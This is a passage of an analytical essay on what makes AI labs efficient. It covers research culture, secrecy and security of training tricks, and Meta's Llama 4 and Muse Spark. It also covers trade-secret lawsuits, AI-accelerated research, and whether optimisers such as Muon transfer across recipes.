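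Once a lab has its tricks, it still has to decide which ones to combine. Ten changes form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, and no lab can test more than a few at full size. If each change has a 5% chance of spoiling the run, the chance that all ten are safe is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Lambert says that labs can't speed up the final decisions about architecture and data by adding people, though they can easily add people to collect data or write tests. Some labs try what he calls a "yolo run", a large run whose choices go beyond the evidence from experiments, and he thinks that managing these well is a rare skill.

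A better method can sometimes replace good coordination. According to a 2026 review of post-training recipes in Interconnects, labs that train a model on mathematics, coding and agent tasks in a single reinforcement-learning run eventually find that gains in one domain come at the expense of another. It is easier to have separate teams each train a specialist model for one domain, then train a single model to imitate them all. The teams then need to agree on less. The method is published, so a badly organised lab can copy it, and a cultural advantage may disappear when somebody finds a technical way around the problem.

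If engineers halve the time a small run takes, researchers can test twice as many ideas on the same chips. Lambert advises labs not to separate engineers from researchers, because the engineers have to build tools for the next model and can't know what it will need without talking to the people designing it. The tests can be small. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations he studied with no more than eight H100s. But his estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later checking at scale, and taste should save the most compute on these.

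People also have to be able to give up on an idea, including their own. Lambert warns against putting a teammate's work into the final model just so that the person can claim a contribution. In his Interconnects essay on Chinese labs, he repeats a story, which he isn't sure is true, that some labs have had to pay a top researcher to stop complaining that an idea didn't make it into the model. He thinks personal ambition gets in the way of good models, somewhat more in American labs than in Chinese ones.

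Finally, somebody has to commit a large budget before the results are known. Any lab could have built on Google's Transformer. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model in 2018 and kept making the models larger, reaching 175 billion parameters with GPT-3 in 2020, although Google had far more computing power. This is perhaps the best example of a lab gaining more from a public trick than the lab that invented it. Liang, who says that innovation starts with confidence, also attributes OpenAI's success partly to historical coincidence. It is hard to tell whether a lab succeeded through conviction or luck, because people remember the bets that paid off.

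### Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Meta had plenty of money and chips when it trained Llama 4, and its researchers could read the same papers as everyone else. On 5 April 2025 it released two models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still training. In a launch post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta claimed that Maverick matched DeepSeek-V3 on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

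In one account of what went wrong, *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, Siegler quotes a press report that DeepSeek's R1 caught Meta off guard in January 2025. Llama models had until then been dense, meaning they used all their parameters on every token. Meta's leaders decided to switch to mixture-of-experts, although some staff wanted to keep the dense design. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts release, as Meta confirms in a passage quoted in Wolfe's *Llama 4*. Meta had very little time between January and early April to change the architecture and train the models, so either it already had such models in progress or it was in a great hurry.

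The most detailed post-mortem, *Meta Superintelligence* by Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes Behemoth's failure to four things, beginning with its attention method. Meta used chunked attention, which cuts a long text into fixed blocks to save memory. In most layers, a token at the start of a block can't attend to the previous block, so the model loses track of its reasoning when its chain of thought crosses a boundary. A common alternative, sliding-window attention, has no such breaks. Patel and colleagues think Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have revealed the problem.

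They also criticise how Behemoth's router assigned tokens to experts. In token-choice routing, the router picks the best few experts for each token. In expert-choice routing, it picks the best tokens for each expert, which keeps all the experts equally busy and so uses the chips well during training. But the finished model writes one token at a time, so the router has hardly any tokens to pick from. Meta changed from expert choice to token choice partway through the run. Patel and colleagues say the resulting model was meaningfully worse than one trained on token choice throughout.

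Meta could have read a warning about this in *OLMoE*, a paper by Lambert's colleagues at Ai2 and others, which found that token choice worked better. The paper came out in September 2024, seven months before Llama 4. But its model used only about 1 billion parameters per token, and Meta's engineers may have doubted that the result would hold for a model hundreds of times larger. They may also have started training Llama 4 before the paper appeared.

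Meta also switched in the middle of the run from public web data to the output of its own web crawler, and then struggled to clean the new text and remove duplicates. Patel and colleagues add that Meta didn't train on YouTube transcripts, which they say every other leading lab did. They also fault Meta's leadership, saying that nobody decided between competing research directions and that some architecture choices went in without proper ablations, which are tests that add or remove one change at a time.

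Few of these problems came from a missing trick. Meta knew of better options and chose badly, or failed to run the tests that would have revealed this, as the culture view predicts. But Patel and colleagues are outsiders who offer these causes as their beliefs, and they were explaining a failure that everyone already knew about. Almost any large run would look careless under the same inspection. Even OpenAI, which has the culture Lambert admires, made a basic mistake with its data. Patel and colleagues report that, partway through its work on GPT-4.5, OpenAI found that some of the private code it used to test the model had been copied from public sources, so some of the model's apparent generalisation was memorisation.

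People close to Meta disagree about the underlying cause. LeCun blames Mark Zuckerberg for pushing the team to move too fast, according to Windows Central. Lambert repeats a widespread rumour that the Llama organisation collapsed because researchers were fighting for their own careers inside a hierarchy. Both explanations could be true, but they would need different fixes.

In mid-2025 Zuckerberg started again with a new team. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a data company, at a valuation of about $30 billion, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge. It also hired researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. According to SemiAnalysis, typical offers were $200 million over four years. *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* (Ngo, 2026) cites an interview in which LeCun said that Wang had no experience of research or of how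 people practise it.

Three months later, on 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that Meta rebuilt its pretraining over nine months and can now reach the same capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute" than Llama 4 Maverick. Meta measured this by training a series of small models with the new recipe, fitting a scaling law to them, and using it to calculate how much compute the recipe would need to reach a given level of performance.

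Maverick uses 17 billion parameters on each token, and according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta trained it on 22 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, training took about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Meta is therefore claiming that it could now match Maverick with less than $2.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The claim rests on Meta's own extrapolation from small models, and Meta doesn't say which test it used.

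Meta's tenfold saving doesn't prove that the lab was transformed, because a year passed between the two releases. At Amodei's rate of progress, 4x a year, an ordinary lab would have saved 4x in that time, so Meta's extra gain is about 2.5x. At Ho's 10x, almost no extra gain remains, though his figure includes post-training and Meta's doesn't. Some of the extra gain must also reflect the weak starting point, because Maverick came from a troubled project. However, Maverick was trained partly on Behemoth's outputs, so if Meta left out Behemoth's compute, it undercounted what the old recipe used, and the true saving was larger.

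Muse Spark also did well by outside measures. The Decoder reports that, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the model closed the gap to the frontier in a single release, though it trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on agent tasks.

Culture is one possible explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta now describes its models as a "scaling ladder", in which it uses each generation to confirm its methods before training a larger one. If Meta really works this way, it has fixed the fault that Patel and colleagues described. Data is another possible explanation. Meta lists data curation among its improvements, worked with more than 1,000 physicians on health data, and has a separate unit building what an internal memo called a "data engine". The knowledge that new hires brought fits the dates best, because the nine months of rebuilding began in about July 2025, just as the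 new researchers were arriving with fresh memories of how their old employers trained models.

Meta changed all three at once, and *Life After Llama* notes that it hasn't disclosed Muse Spark's size, architecture, data or training methods, so outsiders can't tell the causes apart. Meta could separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture by training small models with the old architecture on the new data and with the new architecture on the old data, but it has published no such test. The test also wouldn't show whether the architecture improved because the new researchers knew a better one or because they tested their choices properly.

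Hired knowledge and culture may not be separate, since people bring their habits with them. ByteDance seems to have taken this view in 2025, when it put Wu Yonghui, a former Google DeepMind research vice-president who had worked on Gemini, in charge of its Seed division. According to Wallstreetcn, his predecessor was a strong engineer with a background in search, advertising and recommendation, but had never trained a large language model before taking the job. If one person like Wu can bring good judgement to a new company, then that judgement belongs to people more than to organisations, and it can spread through hiring as tricks do.

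Expertise isn't always enough, though. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, took about 20 of its staff to her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, and raised $2 billion. By January 2026 the company had launched only one product, a service for fine-tuning models, and three senior people had left, according to Verdict. This is weak evidence, because Thinking Machines had far less money for chips than Meta and may not have been trying to build a frontier model.

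Whatever its cause, Meta's quick recovery weakens the case that culture gives a lasting lead. If Meta had a bad culture in April 2025 and a good one a year later, a rich company can buy or rebuild a good culture in about the time it takes to train a new generation of models.

### Who gets the chips at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers must apply to senior executives for computing "credits" before starting a project. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report from early 2026, ten current and former employees describe how the company moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. People close to OpenAI said executives often refused requests from researchers who weren't working on language models, or granted them too little compute to test their ideas properly.

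Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, was among those who left. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it had already learned. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders turned down his requests for more staff and computing power, and that this led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought the existing architecture was more promising.

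Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this picture. He said that long-term, foundational research still gets most of OpenAI's compute and includes hundreds of bottom-up projects, but he gave no breakdown. He and the critics could both be telling the truth if he counts long-term work on language models as foundational and they don't.

The culture view could support either side here. Access to chips seems less open at OpenAI than Liang described it at DeepSeek. But Liang also praised his company for doing very few things, and concentrating compute on language models is one way to do that. People will say that OpenAI had focus if its next models are excellent, or that it neglected research if another lab gets continual learning to work first.

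### What would count against the view

The main objection to explaining results by culture is that people tend to decide what the culture was after they have seen the results. Economists have a similar problem when they calculate productivity as whatever output the measured inputs can't explain, which Moses Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956. If "culture" only means the part of a lab's efficiency that compute, data and known tricks don't account for, then attributing that part to culture can't be wrong, but it also explains nothing.

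Bloom and Van Reenen found a way round this by scoring management practices separately from results. Someone could do the same for AI labs by recording how long researchers wait for chips, how many architecture changes get a proper ablation, and how often a lab abandons a project that a senior person supports. They could then compare how well each lab's next generation of models performs for a given amount of compute. If the scores didn't predict efficiency, that would be strong evidence against the culture view. Nobody outside the labs has the data to do this.

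Lambert's remark about Meta may be the closest thing to such a prediction. He seems to have written it before Llama 4 came out, since he mentions only the long gap between Meta's releases. The remark deserves some credit for that, although it was only one remark about one company.

Lasting differences between labs would also support the view, because habits change slowly. A lab that gets unusually good results from its compute in one generation should usually do so in the next, even after it publishes its tricks and loses some of its staff. Meta doesn't fit this pattern well. Within about two years, it led in open models with Llama 3, fell behind DeepSeek with Llama 4 and came close to the frontier with Muse Spark. Changes in Meta's culture could explain this, but the explanation is only convincing if somebody saw each change before the results.

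New labs are another test of this view. Lambert himself, quoted in Willison (2025), says that many Chinese companies needed only six months to get roughly level with the best open models, and that some started their programmes only after DeepSeek's success. Six months leaves little time for a research culture to form. Some of these labs may have had help from distillation, and the open frontier is easier to reach than the closed one. Still, if almost every lab with the papers and enough chips can catch up this fast, culture isn't deciding who gains from published tricks. It would help to know how many labs had the papers and the chips but failed to catch up, but few people write about those labs.

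## The view that a few guarded secrets give a lead

A new lab can catch up in six months when the methods it needs are public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the most important methods would soon be secret. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the leading labs now made nearly all the progress on frontier algorithms and had stopped publishing it. He expected a few American labs to end up "way ahead", with secrets worth as much as a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger. He thought these secrets deserved the same protection as US plans for bombers and nuclear submarines.

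### What the secrets would be worth

Aschenbrenner gets 10x to 100x by assuming that better algorithms cut the compute needed by half an order of magnitude ($10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2x) a year. At that rate, a rival that missed two years of tricks would be 10x behind, and one that missed four years would be 100x behind. That is a lead of two to four years, but only if the rival finds no tricks itself in that time. If the rival made half as much progress on the logarithmic scale, it would be about 3.2x behind after two years and 10x behind after four.

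He compares this with US export controls, which he guesses make compute about three times as expensive for Chinese labs. At his rate, a year's worth of leaked tricks would offset that increase, if the Chinese labs didn't already have them.

His other argument doesn't depend on the rate. Labs were running short of text to train on, and he thought that more compute alone would then stop helping. Whoever found a way round the shortage, probably through reinforcement learning or artificial training data, would have an advantage that rivals couldn't match by adding chips. A compute multiplier can't measure the value of such a trick, because no amount of compute would bring the old method up to the same score.

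Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and Leo Szilard, after much argument, persuaded him to keep the result secret. A few months later Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong and concluded that graphite wouldn't work in a reactor. The Germans had no published figure to check against, so they turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their project. An AI lab could likewise test a good trick badly, drop it and never learn that it works for a rival. But when many labs are testing similar ideas, the rival would keep the trick to itself this way only if all of them made the same mistake.

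### The forecast two years later

Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, which means by June 2026. If they somehow kept their secrets, he expected labs and countries to diverge far more than before.

Ho saw no such divergence when he reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in April 2026. Open models had stayed roughly the same amount of time behind the frontier, and he guessed, without much confidence, that the gap between Chinese and American labs hadn't changed much either. He also quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, who thinks the gap may be widening. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was the sort of breakthrough Aschenbrenner had in mind, and DeepSeek released R1, which used it, only four months after OpenAI released o1.

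This doesn't refute him, because he expected a small gap if the secrets leaked. The gap would also be small if labs found the tricks independently, or if Chinese labs trained on the outputs of American models, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing. A gap that stayed small despite excellent security would be clear evidence against him, but outsiders can't check how good the labs' security is.

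### How labs guard their tricks

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that Anthropic had recently begun telling people about a compute multiplier only if they needed to know, a practice intelligence agencies call compartmentalisation. He said a company of 1,000 people who all know everything is certain to have a leaker and a spy. Under Anthropic's approach, very few employees could leak all the secrets, though more could leak one.

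To illustrate the policy's effect, take a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, each with a 0.5% chance of leaking what they know in a given year. If all 1,000 know a secret, the probability that it gets out within the year is $1 - 0.995^{1000}$, or about 99%. If only 30 know it, the probability is 14%. If the lab had 20 such secrets, each shared by a different group of 30, it would lose two or three of them in a year on average and keep the rest.

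In practice, information leaks between a lab's internal compartments. Shlegeris guesses that an ordinary technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. Somebody also has to combine the tricks in one model, and researchers can't test how two changes interact unless they know about both.

Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security might slow a lab down by 10%, and says no lab will want to accept that slowdown alone. A lab working 10% more slowly loses a little over a month of progress each year, or six months over five years. If secrecy keeps rivals six months behind, and they don't slow down too, the lost progress cancels out that lead after five years.

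He still thinks labs can defend their secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough. But more people need to know the basic idea, and a leak of that alone could set off a "four minute mile" effect at a rival.

Aschenbrenner compares AI labs to trading firms. People in the business told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet such firms keep their secrets. But labs have less reason to guard a trick, because a lab whose trick leaks loses only its lead and can still train its models more cheaply, while a trading strategy stops making money once enough people use it. Many trading firms also make departing staff wait months before they join a competitor, and Californian law makes it hard for OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same.

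Amodei made a similar argument to Aschenbrenner's in March 2025. In a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, thought they might be succeeding, and asked the US government for help. A secret can be both short and expensive to find, as the Chinchilla ratio was.

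The price depends on how much the lab spends, so it is less impressive than it sounds. A lab with a training bill of $1.1 billion a year saves $100 million from a 1.1x trick. In the same interview, Amodei said that DeepSeek had produced the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American companies, so he evidently didn't think secrecy had prevented this.

Google DeepMind, which for years published more freely than its rivals, has also become more careful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers to protect its lead. Its report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI must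 wait six months before publication. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper now.

The six-month delay may indicate how long DeepMind thinks a trick is worth hiding. But it applies only to papers DeepMind is willing to publish, and DeepMind may never publish its best tricks.

Secrecy didn't keep Google in front. Its Gemini 3 model outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, but by August 2026 Fortune judged that Google's models couldn't compete with the best American ones. This is weak evidence about what secrets are worth, since the labs that overtook Google were keeping secrets too.

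### Lawsuits over secrets

AI companies increasingly sue each other over trade secrets, partly because the law gives AI technology little other protection, according to lawyers cited in *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026). The suit most closely related to training methods was xAI's against OpenAI. In September 2025, xAI claimed that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information to OpenAI.

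Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had shown only that eight employees left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI tried again with a complaint about one engineer, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted techniques he understood. OpenAI replied that the engineer had never worked there and that it had obtained no xAI secrets.

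Judge Lin ruled that asking job candidates about their previous work, as companies routinely do, doesn't amount to asking for secrets, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. She permanently dismissed the case on 15 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. Leaks in job interviews therefore remain hard to challenge in court.

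The court never had to decide whether OpenAI had used anything of xAI's. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, covers how xAI could have proved such use. A finished model reveals little about how a lab trained it, so xAI would probably have needed OpenAI's code and training records. OpenAI could also have argued that it had found the same method independently, which trade-secret law allows.

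So the case provides almost no evidence about whether xAI had a trick worth taking. GPT-5 seems to have needed far less training compute than Grok 4, which is some reason to doubt that xAI had one, but OpenAI could still have lacked a method that xAI used.

Apple's 2026 suit against OpenAI is about consumer hardware, so it has even less to do with compute multipliers, but it suggests another reason to sue. OpenAI countersued in November and said that 400 people had left Apple to work for it, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). It also accused Apple of trying to intimidate others who were thinking of moving. Apple denies the counterclaims. If a lawsuit can discourage people from leaving, a company may have reason to file one even when the secrets in question are worth little.

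### A 2x trick that stays secret for six months

Labs have reason to guard nearly everything, including tricks that give a lead of only a few months. Guarding one more trick takes a lab little effort, and American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. So all this guarding doesn't prove that the secrets give a lead of years, though some people take it as proof.

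Suppose labs A and B have the same amount of compute, and A finds a 2x trick that B will learn about six months later. If the field's methods improve by a factor of $g$ each year, the trick puts A ahead by

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}\ \text{years.}$$

If lab A has a trick that doubles its compute efficiency and lab B doesn't, the trick gives A a lead of 7.6 months in a field that progresses 3x a year, or 3.6 months in one that progresses 10x a year. If A is a year ahead of B overall, the trick accounts for 63% of the lead in the slower field and 30% in the faster one. Once B has the trick, A's lead falls to 4.4 months in the slower field and 8.4 months in the faster one.

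The six-month lead can still be very profitable. If a training run takes three months, A can release its better model in month three, while B can't release a matching one until month nine. A has the better product for those six months, and customers may stay with A afterwards.

A's lead shrinks if B has secrets too. Suppose the two labs together find tricks worth 10x a year, A finds 60% of this progress (again on the logarithmic scale), and both labs keep each trick secret for six months. At any time, A's secret tricks are worth 2.0x and B's are worth 1.6x, so A's net advantage is 1.26x, or little more than a month of progress.

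If A finds a share $s$ of the progress and every trick stays secret for a time $T$, A's lead is $(2s-1)T$, so secrecy gives A a long lead only if A also finds far more than its rivals do. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of one or two years, because he thinks a lead of one or two months would leave no time to make very powerful AI safe. To be one year ahead, A would have to keep its tricks secret for five years if it found 60% of the progress, but for only one year if it found all of it.

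### When AI does the research

AI could give one lab that kind of advantage if the lab has a better model than its rivals and uses it for research before anyone else can. Shlegeris put the insiders' advantage at 2.5 months and expects it to shrink at first, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training them. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and he doubts that it could wait that long now. But if AI speeds up one company's research enough to put it safely ahead, the company will feel less pressure to release anything. It could then keep its best model for itself, and the gossip might also stop.

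Ho, writing for Epoch AI, raises the same possibility. Labs with more compute can run more copies of the best models for research, so their lead could grow even if the ratio of compute between labs didn't change. If they also stopped selling their best models, rivals couldn't train on the outputs.

There are early signs of this at OpenAI. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex. He wrote in September that the new GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that it had let the company bring some plans forward by six months. He was talking about products rather than training methods, and he had a commercial interest in promoting the model. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, though Liberty points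 out that this doesn't make research 3.1 times faster.

Liberty is about whether a private lead grows faster than it spreads to rivals. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the lab has it for six months before its rivals get anything as good. The lab does nine months of work in that time and gains three months. If it always has another such model ready when the old one goes on sale, it gains a full year every two years, as long as the tricks it finds don't leak. If it has each model to itself for only one month, it gains about two weeks each time.

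Aschenbrenner worries about a different sort of leak, the theft of a model itself. He thinks stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not have helped China much, but stealing a model that could do AI research would let China automate its own research. The thief wouldn't need to steal the lab's tricks, because the model could search for them itself.

Rivals might not need to steal anything if their own models are good enough. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a 2026 case in quantum cryptography. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, heard the same open question at a research institute in Berkeley. It concerned unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read later. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem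 a couple of years earlier.

Ragavan and Sahai then both gave the problem to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan had it work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and his colleague Prabhanjan Ananth used a system built at UCLA that helps a model propose solutions and criticise them. The two papers claimed the same result, and the researchers submitted them 3 hours and 18 minutes apart.

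The case doesn't carry over to AI labs very well. The two groups had the same model and the same question, whereas rival labs would be using different private models and might not know which question to ask. Part of the answer was also already public, because Ananth's system began by proposing essentially the same construction that other researchers had published earlier in the year. The new part was the proof that it was secure enough. Neither paper had been through peer review. We also don't know how many people gave the model other open problems and got nothing, since people rarely write about failed attempts.

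The most important difference is how hard it is to check an answer. An expert can check a proof by reading it, but a lab has to train models, sometimes large ones, to find out whether a trick works. AI help should shorten the life of secrets that were safe because nobody else had thought of them. A secret like the Chinchilla ratio would probably last longer, because a rival's model could suggest the right experiments in minutes but the rival would still have to pay for the training runs.

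## Whether a trick keeps its value in another model or at another scale

A trick is fungible only if it gives about the same gain in a rival's recipe as in the one it came from. Researchers can test this by putting many published tricks into one recipe and measuring what each adds. Most add little or nothing, but a few work almost everywhere, and the most valuable ones seem to become more valuable as a lab's compute grows.

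### Published tricks in a single recipe

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but very few of them appeared in widely used models. To find out why, Fedus, Narang and colleagues rebuilt about 50 variants in one Google codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens and compared it with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. Nearly all the variants used the same settings as the standard model, and most used about as many parameters or operations. They tested the models on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

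Most variants did no better than the standard model, and many did worse. Some small changes helped. SwiGLU, which alters a formula inside each layer, cut the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 and raised the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, from 71.7 to 76.0. Other changes helped only by making the model bigger or slower. Most of the remaining changes that helped, including two kinds of mixture-of-experts, had been developed in the same codebase the team used for its tests. The team suspected that gains often depend on details of the code, so a trick that works in one implementation may fail in another.

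Noam Shazeer's involvement makes this harder to interpret. He co-wrote the paper and had also worked on the codebase, SwiGLU and both kinds of mixture-of-experts. The code may have suited his ideas, or he may have been unusually good at finding ideas that work anywhere. Later adoption supports the second explanation, because SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts are now common at labs that don't use Google's code.

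The team might also have implemented some of the tricks incorrectly. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was right. A new trick may also need different settings, so the team tried 25 configurations of one weak variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best lowered its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. But the team ran this check on only one variant, and a lab that badly wanted a trick to work might try far more than 25 configurations.

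In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer tricks and a stronger baseline, which already included SwiGLU. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 23 billion tokens and scored them on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to see how much the scores vary by chance.

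The paper compares 19 modifications with an unmodified baseline, which it counts as a 20th modification. Six scored clearly better than the baseline, six clearly worse, and seven made no clear difference. In 19 comparisons a few tricks will look good by luck, and only two of the six improvements were still clear after correcting for this. The larger of the two was 0.9 percentage points, from a change to attention called Softpick.

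The other survivor, HybridNorm, failed at 3 billion parameters. Training collapsed in all three attempts, at about the same stage each time. Zhao and colleagues tried 12 of the tricks at this size. Training collapsed with three of them. The other nine still helped or hurt as they had in the smaller model, but the ranking of the helpful ones changed. A lab that chose the best trick at 1.2 billion parameters would probably have chosen the wrong one for 3 billion.

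They also found that loss can be a poor measure of a trick's effect. One variant, sigmoid attention, ended with a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks. A compute multiplier calculated from loss would not have reflected most of that drop.

One of the tricks that failed, AttnRes, came from another leading Chinese lab. The team behind Moonshot's Kimi models proposed it in 2026, and it lowered the score by six points in Tencent's recipe. This doesn't show that AttnRes fails in Moonshot's own recipe, because Zhao and colleagues tested only one variant, adjusted no settings to suit it, and used texts of only 1,024 tokens, which are too short for tricks designed for long texts to help.

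Both studies test whether a trick works when somebody simply adds it to a recipe. A lab would care more about whether it can make the trick work, which must be possible more often. Barnett's list for DeepSeek-V3 supports this, since 12 of the 17 innovations on it came from elsewhere. Enough tricks transfer for a lab to build a very good model from other people's work, but it has to find out which ones do.

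### Muon against a well-tuned baseline

Optimisers should be among the easier tricks to move to another model, because a lab can change its optimiser without changing the model's architecture. Muon is the optimiser that researchers have tested most in the past two years. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters as a unit and evens out the update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it.

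*Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimiser reached any given loss with 48% to 52% of the compute that AdamW needed, which would make it about twice as compute-efficient. The gain grew slightly with model size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten optimisers on models of four sizes, tuning each carefully. The fastest, including Muon, were 1.4x as efficient as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1x at 1.2 billion.

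Poor tuning of the old method can make a new one look much better than it is. Suppose AdamW needs 100 units of compute with its best learning rate, but 140 with the poor one a researcher uses. A new optimiser that needs 90 will look 1.56x as efficient, though the true gain is 1.11x. A lab that has already tuned AdamW well can expect only the 1.11x. At the yearly rates that Amodei and Ho suggest, a 1.1x trick is worth only two to four weeks of progress, while a 2x trick is worth months.

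Wen and colleagues also warn against comparing optimisers partway through a run. Labs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the optimiser that was behind can then overtake the other.

Other optimisers have also lost their advantage in larger models. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that a group of methods that use only the direction of each error signal could beat AdamW in small models if each update used enough text, but no longer did so at 720 million parameters.

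Muon's gain doesn't always shrink to 10%. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) repeats the 10% figure for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but a variant that holds the magnitude of each weight matrix fixed was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, and its advantage grew with longer training. So the decline in the original study may have come more from how Muon interacted with one other setting than from a limit of Muon itself. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites a separate study that found a gain of up to 2x even with model size and data well balanced.

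The value of Muon also depends on how many chips a lab wants to use at once. A batch is the text that a model processes between one update and the next. Larger batches let a lab spread the work over more chips and finish sooner, but they can make training unstable. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports runs on models of 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, with up to 3 trillion tokens. Training with Muon stayed smooth with batches two or three times the usual size, while training with AdamW quickly became unstable as batches grew. At 72 billion parameters, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, with batches twice as large as AdamW's. A lab with a huge cluster may therefore get more from Muon than a lab that doesn't need large batches.

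For a small lab, Muon can be a worse choice than AdamW. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimisers on two small language models and two image models. Muon did better in all 20 comparisons when both saw the same data, but AdamW did better on language when both had the same amount of time. Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time in the code the researchers used. They didn't time large runs, where the share is probably much smaller. Muon's performance also fell more than AdamW's when the researchers picked its settings at random, so a lab that won't tune it carefully might do better to keep AdamW.

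It is unclear whether Muon's gain survives the later stages of training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, AdamW models did better than Muon models after fine-tuning, and that larger models reached this point with less data per parameter. But *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found the opposite for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. Using Muon throughout, the model solved 33.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 27.8% with AdamW throughout. Both results could be right if AdamW overtakes Muon at that size only with more data, but labs do train small models on far more than eight times the Chinchilla amount.

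*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. Three labs with different recipes probably wouldn't have risked using it in their most expensive runs unless they had found it useful. Muon seems to help in many recipes, but the size of the gain varies too much to call it "a 2x trick".

### Tricks that are worth more to larger labs

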